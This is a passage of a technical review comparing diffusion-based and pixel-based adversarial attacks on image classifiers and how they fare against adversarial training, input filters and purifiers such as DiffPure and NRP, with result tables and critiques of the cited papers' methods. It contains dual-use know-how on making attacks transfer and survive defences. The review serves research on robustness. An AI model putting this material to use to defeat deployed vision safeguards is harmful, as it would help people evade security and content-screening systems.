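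OPS largely overcomes the difference between architectures without using a diffusion model. It computes gradients over many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image. With only a convolutional surrogate and perturbations limited to 16/255, it fooled ViT on 90.6% of images.

The benchmark also supports the finding that adding convolutional surrogates makes attacks on transformers more successful. When MI-FGSM used four convolutional networks as surrogates instead of ResNet-50 alone, its success rate rose from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin.

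### Six attacks on the same eleven victims

In their paper on the score-based query attack, Chen and colleagues compared several transfer attacks on the eleven networks from the DiffAttack tests. They averaged each victim's accuracy over all the other networks used as surrogates. The table groups their results by type of victim.

| Attack | Five convolutional networks (%) | Four transformers (%) | All eleven networks (%) |
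|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2 | 94.5 | 89.4 |
| S²I-FGSM | 37.2 | 50.4 | 41.9 |
| DiffAttack | 38.6 | 42.2 | 39.4 |
| ACA | 37.8 | 44.0 | 38.6 |
| NatADiff | 33.0 | 37.0 | 34.3 |
| APA-SG | 26.4 | 31.6 | 28.0 |
| APA-GC | 15.1 | 20.4 | 17.7 |

Both APA variants are well ahead, and APA-GC leaves classifiers with less than half the accuracy that DiffAttack and ACA leave them. The 0.8-point gap between DiffAttack and ACA is too small to matter. NatADiff's figures are not directly comparable with the others because it generates new images.

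These figures are averages over surrogates, so they do not show each attack's best result. DiffAttack reached 22.2% with ConvNeXt as the surrogate, which is better than APA-SG's average, though APA-SG would presumably also improve with a good surrogate. The DiffAttack and S²I-FGSM rows match averages of the original DiffAttack results, so they are not an independent replication.

Before any attack, the transformers were about 5 points more accurate than the convolutional networks. The gap stayed between 4 and 6 points under the five diffusion attacks, so these attacks weakened both types about equally, even though five of the nine surrogates were convolutional. Under S²I-FGSM, the gap grew to 13 points. But the model that was hardest to fool under every attack in the table was a convolutional network, ConvNeXt, whose accuracy ranged from 24.0% under APA-GC to 57.1% under S²I-FGSM.

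Pan and colleagues' IDATA paper reports results for individual surrogates. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DiffAttack, ACA, DiffAdvMAP and IDATA had average success rates of 65% to 73% on convolutional networks and 52% to 55% on transformers. With Swin-B, the rates were 60% to 64% on convolutional networks and 60% to 66% on transformers. The transformer surrogate therefore gave more even results across the two families than the convolutional one for all four attacks. The attacks' different ways of optimising the latent seem to have little effect on transfer between the families.

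VENOM, a text-guided diffusion attack, showed the opposite pattern in the same tests. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled transformers 66% of the time and convolutional networks 48%. With Swin-B, it did better on convolutional networks (53%) than on other transformers (45%). Most attacks work best on networks similar to the surrogate, so these results need independent replication.

### JAD: learning from one network of each type

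Li and colleagues designed JAD (Joint Attention Distillation) specifically to work on both convolutional networks and Vision Transformers. Like CDMA, it trains a diffusion model on pairs of clean and adversarial images. JAD makes these pairs with VGG-16 and ViT-B, and its latent diffusion model starts from Stable Diffusion.

JAD also tells the model which parts of each picture matter to the two networks. Grad-CAM supplies heat maps for VGG-16, and the transformer's own attention supplies them for ViT-B. The method first combines the maps from several layers of each network, giving more weight to later layers. It then mixes the two results:

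$$A = \frac{s_{\text{cnn}}}{s_{\text{cnn}} + s_{\text{vit}}}\, A_{\text{cnn}} + \frac{s_{\text{vit}}}{s_{\text{cnn}} + s_{\text{vit}}}\, A_{\text{vit}},$$

where $s$ is the average brightness of each map. If the averages are 0.3 and 0.1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

Because the joint map is a weighted sum, it can highlight a region that is sensitive in only one network, although Li and colleagues describe it as highlighting regions that are sensitive in both. With the weights above, a region with the value 0.8 in the VGG-16 map and 0 in the ViT-B map scores 0.6, while a region with 0.5 in both maps scores 0.5. Multiplying the maps would favour shared regions more reliably.

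The training loss adds three terms to the usual error of the noise estimate:

$$L = L_{\text{denoise}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{attn}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{pert}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{region}}.$$

$L_{\text{attn}}$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the diffusion model's attention map and the joint map, so it falls as the two maps become more alike. $L_{\text{pert}}$ encourages the model to concentrate its changes where the joint map is bright. $L_{\text{region}}$ penalises changes to the latent elsewhere, but as published it compares the stored clean and adversarial pictures, so the model cannot influence it.

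JAD uses the maps only in training. During an attack, it queries the victim up to 1,000 times per image and can change each pixel by at most 16/255. The paper describes this stage in two incompatible ways. In the main text, the attacker sends several candidates to the victim at each denoising step and keeps the one with the highest loss, which requires the victim's output probabilities. In the pseudocode, the attacker improves the image using surrogate models and checks only whether the victim's label is wrong. The reported mean of 1.00 query against DeiT-B fits only the pseudocode.

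The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 and on a subset of ImageNet. CDMA's training pairs came from VGG-16 alone.

| Victim | Type | CDMA, CIFAR-10, targeted (%) | JAD, CIFAR-10, targeted (%) | JAD, ImageNet, untargeted (%) | JAD, ImageNet, targeted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 83.6 | 83.7 | 100.0 | 93.7 |
| DenseNet-169 | Convolutional | 87.4 | 89.5 | 97.6 | 93.7 |
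| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | 80.2 | 83.6 | 98.1 | 93.7 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 80.1 | 82.6 | 95.3 | 57.1 |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 61.2 | 80.7 | 96.3 | 48.7 |
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 64.9 | 78.3 | 97.2 | 47.1 |

JAD's untargeted attacks on ImageNet succeeded almost equally often on convolutional networks and transformers, with a mean of 1.0 to 16.7 queries. On CIFAR-10, JAD beat CDMA by only about 3 points on each transformer in untargeted attacks, but by 19.5 points on ViT-S and 13.4 on DeiT-B in targeted attacks. JAD's targeted attacks on ImageNet, however, succeeded far less often on transformers than on convolutional networks.

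It is unclear how much the attention maps contribute to JAD's gains over CDMA, because JAD also learned from adversarial examples made against ViT-B. Its largest gains were on ViT-S and DeiT-B, which closely resemble ViT-B. Training CDMA on pairs from both VGG-16 and ViT-B would separate the effect of the attention maps from that of the training data. Confining the changes to a few regions does not seem to strengthen the attack. In an ablation, it worked best when JAD could change the whole image during training and became much weaker when JAD could change only a quarter or less.

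Li and colleagues also compared JAD with recent pixel-based transfer attacks. With VGG-16 as the named surrogate, JAD fooled three transformers an average of 81.1% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the best rival, MuMoDIG. They do not say whether JAD's model had still learned from ViT-B in this test. If it had, JAD had information that its rivals lacked.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, JAD's average success rate on transformers was 91.2%, against 77.8% for MuMoDIG. All six of JAD's results in that test are multiples of 1/38, which suggests they come from only 38 images. A success rate of 90% on 38 images has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the size of JAD's lead is uncertain.

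## Results against adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training teaches a classifier with the kind of attack it should later withstand. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the average loss on clean pictures. Adversarial training instead lowers the loss on the worst altered version of each picture within a limit:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J_\theta(x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

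The inner maximum is the classic pixel attack. Nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network, so training runs an approximate attack on each batch of images and updates the weights on the results. The standard form, which Madry and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses PGD as the attack. With ten PGD steps, each weight update takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one.

A faster form of adversarial training takes a single gradient step per picture, but a network can learn to resist that step without becoming robust. Its loss may curve around the training pictures so that the gradient points in a harmless direction, while other changes of the same size still fool it. Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues proposed in 2017, computes some of the adversarial examples on other, fixed networks. The network being trained can't influence their gradients, so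 it has to resist changes computed on other networks, which are the kind used in a transfer attack.

Most tests of diffusion attacks on adversarially trained classifiers use the same four models from 2017 and 2018. Three are versions of Inception-v3. Adv-Inc-v3 was trained on one-step attacks against itself, while Inc-v3ens3 and Inc-v3ens4 were trained on one-step attacks against ensembles of three and four networks. The fourth, IncRes-v2ens, is a larger, related network that was also trained on attacks against an ensemble. Without an attack, the four models correctly classify 84.4%, 79.4%, 78.7% and 90.3% of the ImageNet-Compatible images, in that order, for an average of 83.2%.

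### DiffAttack from an Inception-v3 surrogate

In the DiffAttack paper, Chen and colleagues made adversarial examples using an ordinary Inception-v3 and tested them on the four models. The table gives the remaining accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the averages for ten ordinary networks under the same attacks.

| Attack | Adv-Inc-v3 | Inc-v3ens3 | Inc-v3ens4 | IncRes-v2ens | Average | Ten ordinary networks |
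|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.1 | 49.8 | 53.7 | 70.5 | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| S²I-FGSM | 51.8 | 47.0 | 52.2 | 67.7 | 54.7 | 67.8 |
| NCF | 48.8 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 60.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| PI-FGSM | 42.3 | 45.0 | 44.6 | 62.0 | 48.5 | 58.4 |
| DiffAttack | 46.0 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 58.3 | 47.8 | 65.4 |

DiffAttack and PI-FGSM, a pixel attack that spreads its noise over patches, were practically tied. PI-FGSM did better on Adv-Inc-v3, and DiffAttack did better on the other three classifiers. DiffAttack's images were much cleaner, with an FID of 62.3 against 92.5 for PI-FGSM.

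Oddly, all five attacks left the defended models with lower accuracy than the ordinary ones. This is probably because the surrogate and all four victims belong to the Inception family, and attacks transfer best between similar designs. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how much protection adversarial training gives.

The accuracy gaps suggest which attacks adversarial training hinders. Before any attack, the defended models were 7 points less accurate than the ten ordinary networks. The gap shrank to 4 points under MI-FGSM, so adversarial training may have slightly reduced the effect of the fine noise. It grew to 15 points under NCF, which shifts colours, and to 18 under DiffAttack. Training on pixel noise apparently did less against these broader changes.

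### Which part of DiffAttack helps

Chen and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of DiffAttack against the defended models, again from Inception-v3.

| Version of the attack | Four adversarially trained models (%) | Ten ordinary networks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed directly, no diffusion model | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| Diffusion model, no attention loss | 46.9 | 66.5 |
| Full DiffAttack | 47.8 | 65.4 |

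Moving the attack into the diffusion model lowered accuracy by 21.1 points on the four defended models and by 8.0 points on the ordinary ones. The version without a diffusion model is an easy baseline to beat here because it produces much the same fine noise that the defended models were trained on. PI-FGSM, which spreads pixel noise over larger areas, reached 48.5% without a diffusion model, so that approach can work about as well.

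The attention loss did not strengthen the attack. Accuracy was 0.8 to 1.2 points higher with it on each of the four models. These differences are too small to prove that the loss weakens the attack, but they count against the idea that Stable Diffusion acts as a second surrogate. If flattening the attention map made the change less specific to Inception-v3, it should have helped against defended models too.

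### Newer transfer attacks on the same four models

In their paper on the score-based query attack, Chen and colleagues ran five diffusion-based transfer attacks against the four models and averaged the results over nine surrogates. Their main comparison also included attacks on the ordinary Inception-v3, so their individual figures allow a fairer test of the defence. The table compares the ordinary Inception-v3 with its three adversarially trained versions.

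| Attack | All four defended models (%) | Three defended Inception-v3 versions (%) | Ordinary Inception-v3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 80.8 | 80.5 |
| DiffAttack | 43.9 | 41.5 | 34.5 |
| ACA | 35.4 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| NatADiff | 34.5 | 33.8 | 30.1 |
| APA-SG | 26.0 | 24.3 | 24.0 |
| APA-GC | 16.5 | 15.5 | 12.4 |

The adversarially trained versions of Inception-v3 were 7 points more accurate than the ordinary version against DiffAttack, and 0.3 to 3.7 points more accurate against the other four attacks. The comparison is slightly uneven because the figures for the ordinary version exclude attacks that used it as the surrogate. This should matter little for DiffAttack, since its results with Inception-v3 as the only surrogate average 44.3% on the three defended versions, close to the 41.5% in the table.

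The attacks rank in almost the same order as on the eleven ordinary networks, and APA-GC is again the strongest by a wide margin. IncRes-v2ens kept the highest accuracy under every attack, from 51.2% under DiffAttack to 19.6% under APA-GC, but it was also 6 to 12 points more accurate than the other adversarially trained classifiers before any attack.

### Why querying gets around the defence

Without guidance from the prompt, the query attack reduced the four models' average accuracy to 15.5% with up to 360 queries per image and 9.6% with up to 720. The FID was 59.2 in both cases, only 1.4 points above that of the unmodified photos. Runner-up guidance at its higher strength reduced accuracy to 5.5% but raised the FID to 67.8.

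Chen and colleagues explain that adversarial training is a property of the victim model, and that their attack queries the defended model directly. Adversarial training changes the victim but not a transfer attacker's surrogate, so the two models may share fewer mistakes. Their attack measures how the trained victim's probabilities respond to queries, so it can find weaknesses that remain.

Adversarial training could still make those weaknesses harder to exploit by making the classifier's score less sensitive to changes in the latent. Suppose it reduces the slope of the score along one latent value from 2 to 0.2. ZOsignSGD uses only the sign of its gradient estimate, so it would still move that value by 0.05 in the same direction, but each step would change the score by a tenth as much. The attack would need more or larger steps to reach a wrong label.

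Adversarial training had only a small effect on the attack against these models. With the weaker runner-up guidance and up to 725 queries, the ordinary Inception-v3 kept 3.1% accuracy, and its three defended versions averaged 4.9%. A classifier whose output changes much less with its input would be a harder test.

### Pixel attacks defeat the same models

By 2026, success against the ensemble-trained models no longer distinguished diffusion attacks from pixel attacks. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested six pixel attacks on three of these models in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of 16/255. All six attacks use momentum and average the gradient over 21 transformed copies of the image at each step. The table gives success rates, so higher numbers mean stronger attacks.

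| Pixel attack | Inc-v3ens3 (%) | Inc-v3ens4 (%) | IncRes-v2ens (%) | PGD-trained network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 90.9 | 89.4 | 80.4 | 37.8 |
| DeCoWA | 85.5 | 85.1 | 76.1 | 40.2 |
| OPS (2025) | 86.5 | 88.1 | 79.7 | 41.6 |
| CWT (2025) | 92.6 | 89.8 | 84.2 | 39.1 |
| SID (2025) | 91.7 | 91.6 | 82.9 | 40.0 |
| FRO (2026) | 96.2 | 93.3 | 89.7 | 43.0 |

Liu and colleagues' method, FRO, stretches and shrinks parts of each copy of an image and tilts the copy as if it were seen from an angle. Its success rate averaged 93.1% on the three ensemble-trained models. Those models mislabelled about 52% of the images DiffAttack made using the same kind of surrogate, counting every wrong label as a success. The two teams may have used different photos and network weights, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

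The PGD-trained network in the last column was a much harder target, and the six attacks succeeded only 38% to 43% of the time. Even these rates may overstate the attacks' effect, because PGD-trained networks tend to mislabel many clean photos and the published table does not give this network's clean accuracy. Such errors would also explain why the rates barely differ between attacks.

The four Inception-family models are therefore useful mainly for comparing new attacks with old ones. An attack that fails against them is probably weak, but one that succeeds may still fail against modern adversarial training.

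### Transfer to stronger robust models

RobustBench is a public ranking of classifiers by their accuracy under standardised attacks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, took four adversarially trained ImageNet networks from it, dating from 2020 to 2025. They limited pixel changes to 4/255 and used 500 photos that all the networks in a comparison labelled correctly, so that existing misclassifications could not count as successful attacks.

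Seven pixel attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled that network at least 94.2% of the time. They succeeded only 0.4% to 2.2% of the time on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so for these networks, adversarial training affected the attacks' success more than the shared architecture did.

Robust surrogates worked better against robust classifiers. Plain PGD fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 0.4% of pictures with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but on 6.8% to 7.4% with a robust ConvNeXt, ViT or Swin. Wang and colleagues attribute this to networks that learn to ignore the same fine patterns becoming sensitive to the same parts of a picture. All nine surrogates in the DiffAttack tests were ordinary networks, so DiffAttack might do better against robust classifiers with a robust surrogate.

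These success rates are still low, and full access to the target model did not raise them much. White-box PGD at 4/255 fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 32.2% of pictures and the robust ConvNeXt-B, the newest of the four, on 14.2%. Modern adversarial training gives substantial protection against perturbations within the limit used in training.

### AdvDiffuser on RobustBench models

Adversarial training loses most of its effect when a white-box attacker ignores the limit on pixel changes. In the AdvDiffuser paper, Chen and colleagues attacked three adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, including two that they describe as the most robust convolutional networks in the 2023 RobustBench ranking. The table gives the remaining accuracy on 1,000 photos. Its first results column shows the best known robust accuracy for pixel changes of at most 4/255.

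| Classifier and its developers | Pixel limit 4/255 (%) | GA-PGD (%) | AdvDiffuser (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 (Salman et al.) | 38.1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| ResNet-50 (Salman et al.) | 34.9 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-50 (Engstrom et al.) | 29.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

An attacker does not need a diffusion model to lower accuracy this much. GA-PGD, a pixel attack that raises its perturbation limit in steps, left these classifiers with at most 5.6% accuracy. AdvDiffuser's larger advantage was in how its images looked. On the two Salman networks, they had an LPIPS (lower is closer to the original image) of 0.05, compared with 0.24 for GA-PGD.

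AdvDiffuser had to change images more to fool the robust classifiers. Its LPIPS rose from 0.03 on an ordinary network to 0.05, and its FID from 20.9 to about 26 or 27. An attack on a robust classifier may also succeed by altering the object itself, since following such a network's gradients tends to add recognisable features of the wrong class. AdvDiffuser's mask makes this less likely because it leaves the main object almost unchanged.

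The results on CIFAR-10 were less complete. Chen and colleagues attacked three top-ranked classifiers trained to resist changes with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 0.5. This norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a change of that size spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would move each value by about 2 levels out of 255. The best known robust accuracies within that limit were between 80.4% and 82.3%. Accuracy was between 9.8% and 11.8% under AdvDiffuser, and between 80.2% and 83.0% under GA-PGD.

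The paper mislabels these accuracies as success rates, as it does for the undefended CIFAR-10 network. AdvDiffuser failed on about a tenth of the pictures, and the abstract's "near 100%" fits the ImageNet results better. The settings may explain part of the difference, because the CIFAR-10 attack made one small pixel update at each denoising step, while the ImageNet attack made up to 25.

The team tested AdvDiffuser's other mode, which generates pictures from noise, on an adversarially trained classifier that labels celebrity faces as male or female. The classifier correctly labelled 97.3% of clean photos and 76.5% of photos attacked using PGD with a limit of 8/255. If the requested label counts as correct, the classifier mislabelled 99.1% of AdvDiffuser's generated faces and 91.1% of those from an older GAN-based attack.

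### Why a small pixel limit promises little beyond it

The training objective covers only changes within the limit, so it gives the network no direct reason to resist anything larger. A linear classifier makes the gap easy to calculate. Suppose its score for a photo is a weighted sum of the pixel values, a positive score means the correct label, and this photo scores 1.0. Suppose also that the absolute values of the weights add up to 40. An attacker who may change every pixel by 4/255 can lower the score by at most

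$$40 \times \frac{4}{255} = 0.63,$$

and the label stands. An attacker without a limit could choose pixels that carry 30% of the total weight and change each by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score would fall by 12 × 0.1 = 1.2, and the label would be wrong, although most of the picture might be untouched.

Robustness to small changes sometimes carries over to other kinds of change. The AdvDiffuser team measured this on CIFAR-10 with a network that Engstrom and colleagues had trained against small $\ell_2$ changes. They compared it with two networks of their own, one trained on photos edited by AdvDiffuser and the other on images it generated from scratch. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

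| Attack | Trained on small pixel changes | Trained on AdvDiffuser edits | Trained on AdvDiffuser generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 81.8 | 61.2 |
| Pixel changes up to 8/255 | 33.4 | 8.0 | 22.8 |
| Pixel changes, $\ell_2$ norm up to 1 | 38.6 | 7.8 | 25.4 |
| Colour shifts (ReColorAdv) | 38.0 | 39.0 | 34.4 |
| Changes to JPEG-compressed data | 6.4 | 3.0 | 17.6 |
| Small spatial warps (StAdv) | 0.4 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
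| Changes limited by LPIPS (LPA) | 0.0 | 35.6 | 30.2 |

The network trained on small pixel changes handled colour shifts about as well as pixel attacks, but failed almost completely against warps and changes limited by LPIPS. The LPIPS-limited changes are the most similar to a diffusion attack, because they also allow large pixel changes as long as the picture stays perceptually similar.

Training on AdvDiffuser's pictures raised accuracy under the LPIPS-limited attack from zero to 30% or more. Chen and colleagues conclude that their networks gained some robustness to every attack tested. But any gain was small for the network trained on edited photos under two of the attacks, where it kept only 1.5% accuracy (warps) and 3.0% (JPEG). The network trained on generated pictures was more evenly robust across attacks but mislabelled nearly four in ten clean photos.

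Extending this kind of training to ImageNet would take a lot of computation. The usual training set has about 1.28 million photos, and at DiffAttack's half a minute per picture, one consumer graphics card would need about 440 days for a single pass. The adversarial examples would also go out of date as the network learned, so the training program would have to keep making new ones. Faster generators would shorten the training time, but a network trained on one diffusion attack might still be vulnerable to others, just as robustness to small pixel changes did not extend to warps.

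## Results against input filtering and purification

Most input filters and purifiers target the fine noise that pixel attacks add. Diffusion attacks produce little of this noise, so they should have an advantage against these defences. In the DiffAttack paper, Chen and colleagues give a more specific reason to expect this advantage, based on how diffusion purifiers work.

### Why a denoised picture might survive purification

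DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds random noise to a picture to mask the attacker's changes, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and rebuild the picture. Chen and colleagues point out that DiffAttack's altered latent goes through similar denoising before it becomes a picture, so the changes that remain should survive another round. The optimisation also favours changes that survive denoising, because those that denoising erases cannot lower the attack's loss.

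A calculation shows which changes are likely to survive. Suppose DiffPure adds 150 of 1,000 steps of noise, the setting that Wang and colleagues used in their study of robust classifiers and purifiers. On the standard schedule, this multiplies the picture by 0.888 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.460. A pixel change of 16/255 is 0.125 on the scale from −1 to 1 and shrinks to 0.111, about a quarter of the noise. If the change alternates from pixel to pixel, it is hard to distinguish from the noise, and the model tends to remove it. If it instead brightens a whole block of 16 × 16 pixels, the noise averages out over the 256 pixels:

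$$\frac{0.460}{\sqrt{256}} = 0.029.$$

The change is now almost four times as large as the remaining noise. The model is unlikely to remove it, because real photos also contain such variations in brightness.

But by this reasoning, a broad change should survive whether or not the attacker used a diffusion model to make it. The two methods also denoise differently. DiffAttack denoises a compressed latent with a prompt and no fresh noise, whereas DiffPure adds random noise to the pixels and uses no prompt. A change that survives one process may therefore not survive the other.

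### DiffAttack under NRP and DiffPure

Chen and colleagues tested DiffAttack against DiffPure and NRP (Neural Representation Purifier), a network that removes changes likely to disturb a classifier's internal features in a single pass. They made adversarial examples with an ordinary Inception-v3, purified them and classified the results with the same model. They reported the rise in accuracy after purification in percentage points, so the final accuracy is that rise plus the accuracy before purification.

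| Attack | Accuracy before | Rise under NRP | Final level, NRP | Rise under DiffPure | Final level, DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| DI-FGSM | 0.2 | 22.9 | 23.1 | 52.4 | 52.6 |
| TI-FGSM | 0.1 | 25.8 | 25.9 | 55.5 | 55.6 |
| PI-FGSM | 0 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| S²I-FGSM | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| PerC-AL | 7.7 | 56.8 | 64.5 | 55.9 | 63.6 |
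| NCF | 17.4 | 11.0 | 28.4 | 14.8 | 32.2 |
| DiffAttack | 13.9 | 2.3 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 27.8 |

Purification with either NRP or DiffPure raised accuracy least for DiffAttack, which the team takes as support for its argument. Ranked by lowest final accuracy, however, DiffAttack came only fourth under NRP, where S²I-FGSM left 3.2% accuracy, and second under DiffPure, behind PI-FGSM, which left 21.5%.

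The rise in accuracy shows how much of an attack the purifier undoes, while the final accuracy shows how often the defended classifier is right. The two measures rank the attacks differently because accuracy starts at 13.9% under DiffAttack and at or near zero under most of the pixel attacks. The rise alone can be very misleading. An attack that changed nothing would leave Inception-v3 at its clean accuracy of 80.5%, which purification could hardly raise, so the attack would look the most robust.

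Dividing the rise in accuracy by the share of pictures mislabelled before purification corrects for the attacks' different starting points. By this measure, DiffPure undid 16% of DiffAttack's successes, 18% of NCF's, 21.5% of PI-FGSM's and 47% of S²I-FGSM's, so DiffAttack's changes do seem durable. NRP undid nearly equal shares of DiffAttack's successes (2.7%) and S²I-FGSM's (3.2%).

NCF, which shifts colours without using a diffusion model, survived DiffPure almost as well as DiffAttack did, and on 1,000 pictures the difference could easily be chance. This suggests that how broadly an attack changes a picture matters more than whether it uses a diffusion model. Chen and colleagues could have tested this directly by running DiffPure on pictures from the version of their attack that has no diffusion model, but they tried that version only against ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers.

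The surrogate and the victim are the same classifier in this test, so no success is lost in transfer and the effect of purification is isolated. But the test assumes an unusual attacker, who knows the classifier exactly and doesn't account for the purifier in front of it. For an attacker who doesn't know the classifier, both transfer and purification would lower the success rate.

### Learned denoising, random resizing and smoothing

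The DiffAttack paper also covers four defences whose classifiers the attacker did not have. Three of them ranked highest among the defences in the 2017 competition that supplied the ImageNet-Compatible dataset.

HGD (high-level representation guided denoiser) is a denoising network trained to make the classifier's internal features for the denoised picture match those for the clean original, because a small pixel error can grow as it passes through the classifier's layers. R&P randomly resizes the picture and pads it with a blank border of random width, so that a finely tuned pattern no longer lines up with the classifier's filters. NIPS-r3 is the third-placed entry.

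Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the picture and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. It comes with a guarantee. If a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies receives the winning label, no change with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the limit is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 picture by 16/255 gives a norm of 24.3. The guarantee is therefore far too small to cover these attacks, and only a test can show whether smoothing stops them.

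The table gives the remaining accuracy in per cent, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

| Attack | HGD | R&P | NIPS-r3 | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 77.9 | 76.8 | 65.2 | 62.7 |
| S²I-FGSM | 72.5 | 76.5 | 73.3 | 65.0 |
| PI-FGSM | 73.4 | 68.6 | 57.2 | 37.1 |
| NCF | 71.1 | 66.4 | 74.6 | 29.0 |
| PerC-AL | 95.6 | 94.4 | 96.7 | 74.2 |
| DiffAttack | 62.0 | 65.5 | 70.0 | 52.8 |

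DiffAttack was clearly the strongest attack against HGD and about level with NCF against R&P. It was weaker than PI-FGSM and MI-FGSM against NIPS-r3. Against randomised smoothing, it was much weaker than NCF and PI-FGSM, leaving 52.8% accuracy compared with their 29.0% and 37.1%. Averaged over the four defences, accuracy was 62.6% under DiffAttack, slightly higher than under NCF (60.3%) and PI-FGSM (59.1%).

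PerC-AL hardly transfers, so its row roughly shows the accuracy without an attack. If so, DiffAttack lowered the smoothed classifier's accuracy by about 21 points and NCF lowered it by about 45. The difference may arise because the added noise hides texture, which DiffAttack changes, but preserves the average colour of large areas, which NCF changes. It is therefore too simple to describe what survives as "broad", since different defences preserve different features of a picture.

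### CDMA against filters on CIFAR-10

Liu and colleagues tested CDMA on small images against several simple filters. JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually rounding the fine ones most heavily. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated outliers. Pixel deflection replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the result.

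Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. Three bits give eight levels, about 36 apart. If an attack changes a pixel from 180 to 196, both values round to 182 and the change disappears. But a change from 200 to 216 becomes a change from 182 to 219, which is more than twice as large.

The test also included NRP and guided diffusion purification, which resembles DiffPure but steers the denoising to keep the result close to the input image. The remaining defence, RP-Regularizer, is a training method based on random projections and does not filter the input. The team made adversarial examples against a ResNet-50 and then applied each defence. The table gives attack success rates, so higher numbers mean stronger attacks.

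| Defence | CDMA (%) | Nine other query attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided diffusion purification | 44.2 | 4.9–27.3 |
| JPEG compression | 72.6 | 21.1–61.0 |
| NRP | 77.0 | 15.7–44.5 |
| Median smoothing | 80.2 | 29.2–58.7 |
| Pixel deflection | 90.4 | 78.2–91.1 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 91.5 | 41.8–81.0 |
| RP-Regularizer | 93.9 | 53.8–66.7 |

CDMA beat all nine rivals under every defence except pixel deflection, where ODS was 0.7 points ahead. The pixel deflection results look odd, because ODS succeeded only 4.9% of the time under guided purification and 21.1% under JPEG. Perhaps pixel deflection damages 32 × 32 images so much that the classifier mislabels many of them even without an attack. The table has no figures for clean images, which would show whether this happened. Liu and colleagues also do not state which pixel limit they used.

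The CDMA paper attributes the attack's resistance to the smooth way it generates images, but when the competing attacks stop may matter more. A query attack usually stops as soon as the classifier gets the label wrong, so a slight change to the image can restore the correct label, as rounding did with Latent-HSJA. CDMA imitates images from white-box attacks, which often push well past the decision boundary. Running the competing attacks for longer after their first success would show how much of the gap this explains.

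Generating an adversarial image with a diffusion model is not enough to protect it from purification. CDMA's images come directly from a diffusion model, yet guided purification reduced its success rate from at least 94% to 44.2%. CDMA's model learned to reproduce adversarial noise, while a purifier's model learned from natural images, so the purifier can remove as noise what CDMA's model normally produces.

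### ACA and APA with and without a filter

In the APA paper, Jiang and colleagues attacked defended classifiers using ViT-B as the surrogate. They name Inc-v3ens3, an adversarially trained Inception network, as the victim in the filter tests. They also report results for that network without a filter and for clean images, so readers can separate an attack's effect from damage the filter does by itself. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified.

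| Attack | No filter | JPEG | Bit-depth reduction | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 6.2 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| NCF | 27.4 | 26.8 | 43.9 | 39.6 |
| Diff-PGD with momentum | 32.1 | 32.2 | 38.8 | 27.4 |
| ACA | 59.8 | 59.7 | 63.4 | 63.7 |
| APA-SG | 66.8 | 66.7 | 71.0 | 63.0 |
| APA-GC | 72.5 | 72.4 | 74.3 | 71.2 |

JPEG compression made almost no difference to any of these attacks. Bit-depth reduction made the classifier less accurate on every set of images, including the clean photos.

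DiffPure more than doubled the errors on clean photos, which hides part of its protective effect. Subtracting each column's clean-photo errors gives a fairer, though approximate, comparison. Diff-PGD added 25.3 points of error without a filter and 12.0 with DiffPure, so purification removed about half of its effect. DiffPure removed 21% of APA-SG's effect, 15% of APA-GC's and 9% of ACA's. NCF's effect grew from 20.6 points to 24.2 with DiffPure.

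This order fits poorly with the survival argument. Diff-PGD computes its loss on a denoised copy of the picture, yet it lost the most effectiveness, while NCF, which uses no diffusion model, lost none. However, Diff-PGD has to start from changes within a pixel limit, and its denoiser removes only a little noise by default, whereas ACA and APA change the picture much more.

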